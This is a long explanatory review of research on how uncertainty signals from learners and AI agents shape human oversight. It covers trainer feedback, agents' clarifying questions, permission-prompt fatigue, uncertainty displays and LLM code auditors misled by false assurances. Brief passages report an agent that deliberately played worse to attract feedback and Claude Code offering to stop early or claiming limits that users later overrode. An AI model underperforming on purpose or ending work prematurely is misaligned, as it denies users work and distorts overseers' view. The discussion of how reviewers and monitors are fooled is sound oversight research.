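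The researchers recruited 70 people online and analysed the 51 who trained an agent properly. These trainers could return as often as they liked for seven days. A control group of 16 saw only the game. Another 19 also saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty, and the last 16 saw a graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The agents learned in the same way in all three groups and had no access to the graphs, so the graphs could affect them only through the trainers.

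The uncertainty bar showed how unfamiliar the current board was:

$$U(s_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i d_i, \qquad (w_1, w_2, w_3) = (0.55,\ 0.30,\ 0.15)$$

Here $s_c$ is the current board, and $d_i$ is its distance from the $i$-th most similar board on which the trainer has already given feedback. The program computed the distance from 46 features, including the height of each column and the number of holes.

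Suppose the three distances are 2, 4 and 10. The uncertainty is 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.8. If the trainer presses a key, the current board becomes a board with feedback, at a distance of 0. The three smallest distances are now 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 1.2. It falls by the same amount whether the trainer approves or disapproves, and whether or not the judgment is sound. The bar measured how little feedback the agent had received on similar boards, not how likely its next move was to be bad.

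| What the trainer saw | Trainers | Key presses, compared with control | Pieces placed during training, compared with control | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only (control) | 16 | 1 | 1 | 926.5 |
| Uncertainty bar | 19 | 3.9 times | 2.7 times | 645.1 |
| Performance bar | 16 | 1.7 times | 5.7 times | 1,241.8 |

Trainers who saw the uncertainty bar gave 3.9 times as much feedback as the control group, a statistically significant difference, and kept giving it long after the other trainers had slowed down. But their agents cleared 30% fewer lines than the control group's. The performance bar drew less extra feedback, and that group's agents cleared 34% more lines than the control group's.

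Neither difference in lines cleared was statistically significant (p = 0.24 for the uncertainty bar and 0.27 for the performance bar). These results don't fully support the claim in the paper's summary that performance rose only when trainers saw performance information. With so few trainers, the experiment could have missed a real effect in either direction. The safer conclusion is that nearly four times as much feedback brought no detectable improvement.

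Li and colleagues explain the result with the maxim "you get what you measure". Trainers who saw the uncertainty bar tried to lower it, and the easiest way was to press a key even when they had no opinion about the move. Trainers who saw the number of lines cleared tried to raise it, which was the aim of the game.

The distribution of feedback is consistent with this. From about the 300th piece of feedback onwards, trainers with the uncertainty bar spread theirs over a wider range of boards than the other trainers did. Within the uncertainty-bar group, trainers who spread their feedback less had better agents.

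To test the explanation further, the researchers simulated distracted trainers. They added random approval or disapproval to a proportion of the moves that had received no feedback in the control group's records, then trained new agents on the altered records. When they added feedback to 25% of those moves, the agents' final performance and average uncertainty came close to those of the real uncertainty group. After the first 400 pieces, adding feedback to 50% of those moves matched the recorded uncertainty better, which suggests that trainers became more distracted once their agents had stopped improving.

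The simulation shows that careless feedback could have produced the result, but it can't show what the trainers were thinking. The bar may also have drawn honest feedback towards unusual boards that mattered little for good play.

Among trainers who saw the uncertainty bar, those who scored higher on empathy in a questionnaire tended to train worse agents, with a correlation of −0.73. Perhaps the people most responsive to the agent's apparent confusion were the most distracted by it. But the group was small, and this was one of 24 correlations the researchers tested.

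### More attention and better teaching

The 2015 Tetris agent is dated, since it learned a single game from key presses and 46 hand-chosen features. A tall bar in its display meant that a board was unfamiliar. Later work by Hayes and colleagues and by Chatrath and colleagues improves on this display by measuring how well a low score indicates a wrong answer.

The later work also evaluates the agent and its reviewer together. In the formula from *READY or Not*, sending a group of cases to people raises reliability only if people get more of those cases right than the agent did. Sonnet got about 61% of verdicts right in the half where it was less confident. A reviewer who gets 90% of those right would raise reliability a lot, but one who gets 55% right would lower it, however many cases the display of uncertainty sends for review.

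The recent studies don't test how reviewers behave. Li and colleagues watched people respond to a crude signal, whereas Chatrath and colleagues tested a better signal but assumed how reviewers would respond to it. A team that shows its reviewers a count of unresolved warnings could repeat the Tetris result if the reviewers can clear a warning without resolving the underlying problem.

Other studies of learners also distinguish how much help they get from how much it benefits them. The sidebar to Calarco's article reports research by Ido Roll and colleagues on high-school students who used a geometry tutoring program. Students who overused its help button learned less, while those who asked for help mainly on the hardest questions learned more. Students who knew little about a question did better when they tried and failed repeatedly without help.

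Li and colleagues cite an earlier artificial agent whose gaze revealed its uncertainty. People gave it less redundant guidance, but it learned no better. Li and colleagues also cite an agent that played worse on purpose when feedback became sparse. This brought it more feedback but lowered its performance.

A display of uncertainty can therefore attract attention without improving teaching, so developers need to measure both. They can measure attention by counting the warnings that reviewers open, but to find out whether the attention helps, they have to count the errors that reviewers correct and check whether the system makes fewer of them afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about companies that report how much AI-written code passes through human approval. The volume doesn't show how closely anyone read the code or whether the approval step changed any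 decisions.

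## When the overseer steps in

To correct a learner mid-task, an overseer has to notice a problem, decide that it is worth an interruption, and step in before the learner moves on. The learner makes this easier when it pauses or asks a question, because it has stopped while an answer can still change its next step.

### Robots that hesitate

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal tested this idea at MIT with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which the player teaches a simulated robot to bake a cake. Thomaz (2006) explains in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that the robot learns by trial and error, keeping an estimate of how good each action is. Before acting, it finds every action whose estimate is close to the best and spends one second looking at the object each would use. The robot therefore glances at a single object, such as the bowl, when one action stands out, but looks around the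 kitchen for up to four seconds when four actions seem about equally good. During this pause, the player can click on an object, and the robot then chooses an action that uses it.

More than 75 people played the game online. Some taught the robot that looked at its options, and others taught one that waited for the same length of time before every action. The reported statistics imply that this comparison covers 53 players.

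The robot never had more than five actions to choose from. Thomaz counted three or more near-equal options as high uncertainty and three or fewer as low, so guidance at exactly three options falls in both classes. Gaze raised the share of guidance that came at high uncertainty from 36% to 48%, and lowered the share at low uncertainty from 85% to 79%. Separating out the overlap gives these shares:

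| Options the robot was considering | Share of guidance without gaze | Share of guidance with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

Both of the changes Thomaz reports were statistically significant, in tests that looked only for a change in the predicted direction.

Players therefore gave more of their help when the robot was unsure, but they may not have been reading its gaze. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, point out that players could give guidance only during the pause, and the gazing robot paused for longer when it had more options. Even someone who clicked at random moments would have given it more guidance during those longer pauses. Testing a robot that paused for just as long while staring straight ahead would separate the two explanations. The comparison also covers only when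 players helped, not how well the robot learned to bake.

A robot's glance can also expose a mistake that the robot has not detected. Thomaz analysed sessions in which 18 people taught a physical robot called Leonardo the names of three buttons and then told it to switch them all on. For half of them, Leonardo looked at the button it took the person to be pointing at and shrugged when confused, while for the rest it gave no such cues. In sessions with at least two errors, people took an average of 112 seconds with the cues and 293 seconds without them. Thomaz attributes part of the gap to people seeing Leonardo look at the wrong button and correcting the label at once. However, there were few such sessions, and Leonardo used many cues together.

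People can also misread a signal. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz describe Simon, a humanoid robot that learns concepts such as "snowman" (a small paper circle above a large one) from examples. Simon keeps all the definitions that best fit the examples so far and finds the new example they disagree about most. To request that example, the robot points at the piece to replace, looks towards pieces of the right shape and size, and lights up its ears in the colour it is requesting.

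Seven people taught this version of Simon, and five of them did not realise that it was asking for a particular piece. One interpretation was that red ears meant anger. These five reached 71% accuracy in 32 minutes of teaching. The two who understood the gestures reached 94% in 20 minutes, and two other people who taught a version without gestures reached 80% in 25 minutes. Nine people are too few for any of these differences to be statistically significant. But the five gave the robot nearly twice as many uninformative examples as the people who saw no gestures (30% against 16%), perhaps because they assumed that Simon was keeping track for them.

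Both people who understood Simon's questions wanted more control over the lesson. One came to rely on the questions. When the questions stopped, this person grew sceptical and added examples that Simon did not need. Once a learner has shown that it asks when unsure, its silence also affects what the teacher does.

### When a question is worth the interruption

The cost comparison in *Act or Escalate?* also works in units of time. If $p$ is the agent's chance of error, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of interrupting the overseer, and the answer removes the error, the agent should ask when

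$$p \times L > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a question takes 5 minutes of a developer's time and an error takes 60 minutes to fix, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 5/60, or 8.3%.

An agent can follow this rule exactly and still choose badly, because it has to use its own estimate of $p$. Suppose it believes its chance of error is 5% when the truth is 20%. It proceeds because it expects to lose only 3 minutes by doing so, compared with 5 for a question, but the true expected loss is 12 minutes. The opposite mistake wastes less time in this example, because an agent that believes 20% when the truth is 5% spends 5 minutes to avoid an expected loss of 3. An agent that believes 10% when the truth is 20% loses nothing, since it asks anyway. Models often give little sign of their own errors, so underestimating $p$ deserves more concern than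 overestimating it.

The assumption about the answer is generous. The overseer may answer wrongly, or the answer may come too late to save work already done. If an answer averts only a share $r$ of the expected loss, asking costs $c$ plus the loss that remains, $(1-r) \times p \times L$, and the rule becomes

$$p \times r \times L > c$$

With $r$ at one half, the threshold in the example doubles to 16.7%.

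*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as work proceeds. The researchers removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it at a set point in the run. The agents could not ask for it, so the timing did not depend on their judgment. In the table, a "goal" is what the agent should produce and an "input" is the data it should use. Each number is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

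| Missing information | No answer | Answer at 10% of the run | At 50% | At 90% | Full information from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, software repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, software repair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On the short tasks, an early answer about the goal helped almost as much as full information, but an answer halfway through had lost most of that value. In software repair, learning the goal even at 90% of the run raised the chance of success from 0.46 to 0.71, which contradicts the stronger claim in the paper's summary that any answer in the second half of a run is worse than none. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences within a row mean little.

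### Agents that ask too rarely or too often

Asking may help most before the agent can know what it needs to ask. Trinh and colleagues built 300 tasks with three to five gaps each, such as a missing value or two conflicting instructions, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss the gaps that appear only during the work.

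The models failed in different ways. On the same database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant, compared with 54% for Claude. Claude had both problems on software tasks, where it found 35% of the gaps and only 26% of its questions were relevant.

The agent has to resolve every gap to pass this test, so it fails if it misses even one. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts. In the experiment, its success rate over three attempts fell from 91% with full information to 39% when it had to decide what to ask. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for asking relevant questions that covered the gaps. The model got better at both asking questions and finishing tasks, so training at least partly determines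 how a model asks.

*CONTRA* likewise reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. Gulati and colleagues let three models ask freely in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. The researchers consider this too late for questions about goals, but they base that judgment on results from other tasks. On the office tasks in these sessions, supplying the goal after 10% of the run did not help (0.11, against 0.12 with no answer).

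Other agents interrupt more than they need to. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight models on customer-service tasks, with another model playing the customer. They counted each question as one unit of attention, adding up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, for instance because the customer had already given the answer. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

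Limiting agents to one, two or three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score. Averaged over the three limits, the score fell from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100, while the demand on attention fell by more than half. Whether this saving justifies the lower score depends on $c$, the value of the user's time. When agents also checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the demand on attention fell by another 13% with little further loss of score. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention as any other model. How often a model asked questions did not predict how much it gained from asking.

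### Questions and interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic studied half a million Claude Code sessions for its February 2026 report on agent autonomy. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as tasks became more complex, but interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions. Anthropic's text gives no exact rates, but Cosmic, a software company, puts them at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions on the most complex tasks.

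Some stops did not express doubt about the work. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches. Its next most common reasons were to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others interrupted because they already had enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%).

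A question can even be an attempt to end the work. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines sessions in which a person and Claude Code worked to speed up low-level code. Of the 35 structured questions Claude asked, 24 included an option to stop or accept the current result. The paper reports that the large improvements came after the person rejected a limit Claude claimed or sent it to look at a different part of the system. An overseer who treated each question as just a request for a decision could have ended the work early.

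The claim that Claude asks more often than people interrupt does not hold in every group of users. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users also corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46% of turns. The developers were early adopters of a logging tool, and the researchers may have counted fewer kinds of question than Anthropic did, so their asking rate is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

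Experienced users also supervised differently from newer ones. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without asking them to approve each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits both trends, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and the people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

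These figures don't measure whether Claude paused at the right moments. Suppose 16 of every 100 turns need a question. An agent that asks on exactly those turns has the same asking rate as one that picks 16 turns at random, which would include only two or three of the right ones on average. Both could ask more often as tasks get harder. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Claude also rated the complexity of the tasks, and sessions with many questions may have looked more complex to it.

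Researchers can't judge an agent's pauses from logs alone, because logs don't record what the agent would have done without an answer. They also don't record whether an answer would have changed the result on turns when the agent didn't pause. An experiment could have the agent proceed on its best guess in a random share of the cases where it would have asked, then compare the outcomes with those of the cases where it did ask. Researchers would also have to check a sample of the turns on which it asked nothing.

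### Repeated prompts and careless answers

The stopping rule treats each interruption separately, but people who face many prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

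Fatigue may explain part of this fall. But people who click through quickly see more prompts, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so most of the failure came before they had seen many prompts. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake.

Suppose a prompt takes six seconds, or 0.1 minutes, and an error wastes 60 minutes. If people catch 17% of errors when prompted, the prompt is worth showing when the chance of error exceeds 0.1 / (0.17 × 60), or about 1%. If they catch only 5%, the threshold rises to 3.3%. An agent that keeps asking about safe actions may lower the catch rate and so make its later warnings less useful.

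Everyday use suggests that people respond to what a prompt contains as well as to how many they have seen. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, agents handed over a plan in only 0.1% of their tool calls, but this was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. A plan shows users a decision they can judge, while a single command may not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script can authorise whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports it analyses about agents and users' files, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt.

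An increase in automatic approval is therefore weak evidence that users trust the agent more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A developer who turns off approval prompts after a hundred harmless commands may have learned nothing about how the agent handles a dangerous one.

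In August 2026 Anthropic began making automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A classifier checks each action, and when it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of paid testers. Users now see fewer prompts, and the remaining ones are more likely to concern something risky. That should give users more reason to read them, but we can't tell from the testers' results whether they do, because those results come from manual approval.

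## What the overseer checks and corrects

An overseer who has stepped in still has to choose what to check. When the learner shows doubt about one part of the work, the overseer turns to that part and may read the rest less carefully.

### Which example to teach next

Huang and colleagues tested an on-screen version of the robot that looks towards the bin it expects its teacher to use, in an online study with 87 people. The objects lay in two rings around three bins. Objects on the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those on the outer ring in the bin of the same shape. When the teacher clicked on an object, the learner moved towards the bin it expected and announced its guess, and the object then went into the correct bin. Each person taught the task once without these guesses and then once with them, using as few examples as they could.

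The researchers varied what the learner started with. Some people taught a learner that had no preference among the possible rules, others taught one that strongly favoured the nearest bin, and the rest taught one that could never learn the outer-ring rule because it could not perceive shape.

Seeing the guesses changed what people taught. The learner that favoured the nearest bin and the learner without shape both had trouble with the outer ring, so people showed them more outer-ring objects. The learner that favoured the nearest bin then sorted better than when people could not see its guesses. The learner without shape sorted worse, although people gave it more examples. It may have tried to fit the outer-ring examples by distance, which would have disturbed the rule it could learn. Like the trainers who worked to lower an uncertainty bar, its teachers put effort into something that did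 not improve the learner, but they gained a more accurate idea of what it knew.

The learner's guess mattered more than its confidence. In one version, the learner moved faster when it was surer, and in another it always moved at the same speed. The two versions did not differ significantly in which objects people chose, how many they used or how well the learner did. But when the speed was fixed, people tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the outer-ring rule.

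Seventeen students then taught a physical robot that favoured the nearest bin. Nobody explained its gaze to them. Nine realised that it was related to what the robot believed, while the others thought that the robot was watching them or nodding. Only the nine taught more outer-ring objects and got better results. Everyone had taught without gaze first, but the eight who misread the gaze did not improve, which suggests that practice alone did not cause the improvement. The groups are very small, and the nine may have been better teachers anyway. Almost nobody noticed that the robot's head moved at different speeds.

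### A learner that models its teacher's beliefs

Teachers can also choose poor examples because they are wrong about what the learner knows. The learner in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) estimates what its teacher believes about it and tells the teacher when that belief seems mistaken.

The teacher sorts cards into two bins so that the learner can work out the rule. Each card has a colour, fill, number and shape, and each of these has three possible values. A rule might put red cards in Bin 1 and blue cards in Bin 2, and allow green cards in either. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 rules of this kind.

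Suppose the teacher starts by putting a red card in Bin 1. A learner that crosses out every rule the card contradicts has 16 left. A second red card in Bin 1, with a new fill, number and shape, would reduce these to 10. A green card with the same new features would reduce them to 8, because it also rules out the possibility that green belongs only in Bin 2. If all the remaining rules are equally likely, the information gained from each card is

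$$\log_2\frac{16}{10} \approx 0.68 \text{ bits (red)}, \qquad \log_2\frac{16}{8} = 1 \text{ bit (green)}$$

The green card is the best choice available, so the red card's relative information gain is 0.68 / 1, or 68%. Callaghan and colleagues used this kind of ratio to score each card that people placed.

The researchers expected people to keep choosing red and blue cards because these resemble the rule, and to neglect the cards that eliminate alternatives. To estimate what the teacher thinks it has learned, the learner compares the teacher's choices with those it would expect from teachers with different degrees of this bias.

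By default, the learner makes a confidence statement, which begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if" and names the part of the rule where more information would help it most. If the learner estimates that the teacher has misjudged what it knows, it first makes an understanding statement, such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", and then adds that the class could still be fill.

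Thirty people each taught three learners. One learner made both confidence statements and understanding statements. Another made two confidence statements, timed for when an understanding statement was due under the model of the teacher. The third made two confidence statements at random moments. This design let the researchers separate the effect of what a learner said from the effect of when it said it.

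After a single confidence statement, people chose more informative cards for both learners that used the model's timing than for the one with random timing (p < 0.0006 and p < 0.025). The content of the statements also mattered. An understanding statement told people what they seemed to be trying to teach and that the learner had not yet understood it. After a double statement, people chose better cards if it included an understanding statement than if it consisted of two confidence statements, whether those used the model's timing (p < 0.0025) or random timing (p < 0.003).

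Better cards did little to shorten the lessons. The three learners did not differ significantly in the number of cards they needed (p < 0.082), although in a direct comparison the learner with understanding statements needed fewer than the one that shared its timing (p < 0.044). People also tended to make fewer premature attempts to end the lesson with the learner with understanding statements, but not significantly so (p < 0.10). The researchers found no difference in thinking time, total time or the number of cards people placed after the learner already knew the rule. They suggest that the task was simple enough for people to teach any of the learners adequately.

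People rated feedback as more useful when it included statements of understanding, but they were no more confident that the learner understood them, and many said they couldn't tell the learners apart. The learner had improved people's choice of cards without their noticing. This would be more worrying if a learner shaped its teacher's beliefs for its own ends.

### Right answers that sound unsure

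Teachers usually correct wrong answers and move on after right ones. But a student who is right and unsure may have guessed, and may get a similar question wrong later. In *Student Uncertainty*, Forbes-Riley and Litman describe an experiment with ITSPOKE, a computer program that teaches physics by spoken conversation. In their earlier recordings, right but unsure answers made up about a fifth of the points at which students were wrong or in doubt. Students who gave more of these answers tended to learn less, though the correlation (−0.37) was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

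A hidden person listened to each of the 60 students and judged whether each answer was right and whether it sounded unsure. For one group, this person reported right but unsure answers to the tutoring program as wrong, so that the program explained the point further or asked more about it. A second group received this extra teaching only after wrong answers. A third received it after wrong answers and a random share of right ones, to test whether extra teaching helped even when it wasn't tied to uncertainty. All three groups learned, but none learned significantly more than the others. The researchers suspected that one physics problem, lasting 20 to 25 minutes, was too short to produce a difference.

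They repeated the experiment in 2007 with 81 students and five problems, and added a group for whom the form of the extra teaching depended on both how correct and how certain the student was. Drummond and Litman (2011), in *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models*, report that only the group that got the simple extra teaching after wrong answers and after right but unsure ones learned more than the others. Extra teaching after random right answers did not have this effect, so the gain depended on which answers the program followed up. In *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system* (2011), Forbes-Riley and Litman describe this as, to their knowledge, the first evidence that responding to uncertainty during computer tutoring improves learning.

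The benefit was smaller when the program had to detect uncertainty itself, from the student's voice, wording and place in the conversation. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011), in *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation*, found that students learned more with the automated version than with two versions that ignored uncertainty, but the difference was significant only for some students. Because of detection errors, the program gave less extra teaching than it should have. When it recognised uncertainty correctly, students' performance at that point improved significantly.

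An earlier tutoring program used only hedges, filled pauses such as "um", and slow answers as signs of doubt. Forbes-Riley and Litman report that its special responses improved learning significantly when it gave them after every answer, but not when it gave them only after answers that sounded unsure. A teacher who cannot detect doubt reliably may do better to follow up on every answer.

When a coding agent picks the right design but admits that it guessed, a reviewer who only accepts the code gives the agent no basis for choosing correctly next time.

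### Doubt about a word, a step or a whole answer

A language model's answer can contain dozens of claims, so a display of uncertainty has to show what the uncertainty applies to. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. People could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

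One group saw no uncertainty display, and another saw a single bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with the more uncertain words shaded in darker red. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no display.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
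|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09* | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96* | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0%* | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people more likely to agree with the AI, but no more likely to be right. This may be because a few dark words made the paler ones look reliable, but the experiment did not test that.

People who saw the diagram clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They did less outside checking even though they were less sure of their answers than that group. Neither of the other displays significantly reduced outside checking. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because a separate analysis in the paper gives much lower rates for the diagram group, 12% when the AI was right and 20%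 when it was wrong.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without outside sources. People who saw it searched the web for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right, which supports this explanation. Their accuracy also did not fall measurably. But the researchers chose questions that a search engine would not readily answer, so skipping a search may have done little harm. It could do more harm when a quick search would reveal the AI's mistake.

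The experiment also can't show that the level of detail alone caused these differences, because the displays differed in other ways. The researchers calculated the word-level figures from token probabilities but asked the model to state the others. Shaded text, a bar and a diagram also look very different.

### Telling the reader what might be wrong

A percentage shows how doubtful a passage is, but not what might be wrong with it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a display that marks particular details, or links between claims, and ranks them by priority. It explains how each one might be wrong and suggests a way to check it. In a sentence about someone's legal work, for example, a reader might need to check the city, the firm and the number of firms separately.

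Eighteen people each reviewed two AI-written texts, one with U-Lens and one in which every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. The texts were biographies, accounts of events or scientific explanations. The reviewers had to prepare each text for a teammate and could make only five checks on it.

Compared with the sentence labels, U-Lens most clearly helped reviewers choose what to check. They spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wrote better notes for the teammate. Once they had chosen a passage, they judged it correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not significant.

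Thirteen reviewers said U-Lens drew their attention to facts they would normally have assumed were right. One gave the example of a person's birthplace. Reviewers also kept some control over how they checked, following the tool's main suggestion in only 43 of 90 cases.

### Alarms and assurances

AI overseers also have to decide which parts of the evidence to check. Companies use language models to look for security flaws in code, often with help from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The analyser's notes may be warnings, such as "this value is not checked", or assurances that the check exists.

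In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when the notes are false. They used pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one in which programmers had repaired it. For the flawed version, they wrote false assurances that the missing check was present. One note said that line 12 checked a value, although that line only returned an error code. For the repaired version, they wrote false warnings that the new check was missing. A model could refute either kind of note by reading the function. The researchers compared a model's verdicts when given false notes with its verdicts when given true notes about the same operations.

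False assurances lowered the share of flawed functions that the model deepseek-chat detected from 75% to 64%. False alarms did not make it judge more repaired functions to be flawed. It correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms. The models typically responded to an alarm by going to the line in question, finding the check and dismissing the note. They more often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances.

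To compare models, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

$$A = \bigl[P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})\bigr] - \bigl[P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{true notes})\bigr]$$

The first bracket covers flawed functions and the second covers repaired ones. If deepseek-chat gave a verdict every time, its first bracket is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 and its second is 0.21 − 0.33 = −0.12, so $A$ is 0.23. A model that followed both kinds of note equally would score 0.

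After choosing this measure, the researchers applied it to seven further models. The average was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and six of the seven scored above 0. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called most functions flawed regardless of the notes. False assurances reduced detection by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's 11 model set-ups. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. False assurances barely reduced its detection on the first set of functions, but reduced it by 11 points on a later set.

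Assurances might be harder to refute. To refute an alarm, a model has to find one check, but to refute an assurance it has to show that no such check exists. Liu and Gao therefore asked deepseek-chat to verify each note separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so in the original audits it had mostly failed to investigate the assurances. Difficulty may still have contributed, because the model refuted every false note for 48 of 57 repaired functions but for only 36 of the 57 flawed ones. It also rejected 45% of the true alarms, so its readiness to dispute alarms did not always reflect good judgment.

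Instructions to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 18 points on the functions where the researchers developed the idea, but by only 7 points on new functions, which was not significant. A separate verification step worked better. After deepseek-chat saw which notes the code contradicted, its accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on another new set of functions. Accuracy for qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, which was not significant.

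A coding agent's report that "all tests pass" is also an assurance. Liu and Gao did not test such reports, but a reviewing model might likewise accept one because the work appears to have been checked already. An admission of doubt would encourage the reviewer to check the work itself.

### When a flag clears the rest

If a display marks some passages as doubtful, readers may assume the unmarked ones are sound. Several people who used U-Lens described doing this. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to reading unmarked text less carefully. But another user, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems the tool had missed.

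Skipping unmarked text can be sensible if the marks cover most of the errors. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, four of them wrong, and a tool flags five. If three of the errors are among the flagged claims, only one remains among the other 15, so their error rate is about 7%, compared with 20% for the whole report. If only one of the errors is flagged, the other 15 claims contain three, and their error rate is still 20%. A reader who skips them will miss three of the four errors.

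A tool that flags only two claims, both wrong, wastes no checks, but it would miss two of the four errors in this report. Similarly, the figure of 0.13 wasted checks shows that U-Lens directed people to real errors, but not how many errors remained in the text they didn't check.

Liu and Gao's results are mixed on whether AI auditors behave in this way. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs when it had no notes. With true notes presented as a checklist, it did so in only five or six, because it labelled more functions safe after working through the list. But in the main study, true alarms about parts of the code away from the repair barely changed the accuracy of the two models tested (0.00 and +0.01). If those alarms had drawn attention away from the flaw, accuracy should have fallen. However, these figures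 combine flawed and repaired functions, so a gain on one could have cancelled out a loss on the other.

The evidence about human readers is mainly their own accounts of how they read. A more direct test would be to plant errors in unflagged sentences and compare how often readers find them with and without flags on other sentences. Mei and colleagues recommend that tools also state clearly what they have and have not checked. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a tool checked an unflagged sentence and found no problem or never checked it.

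## How expressed confidence affects judgments of ability

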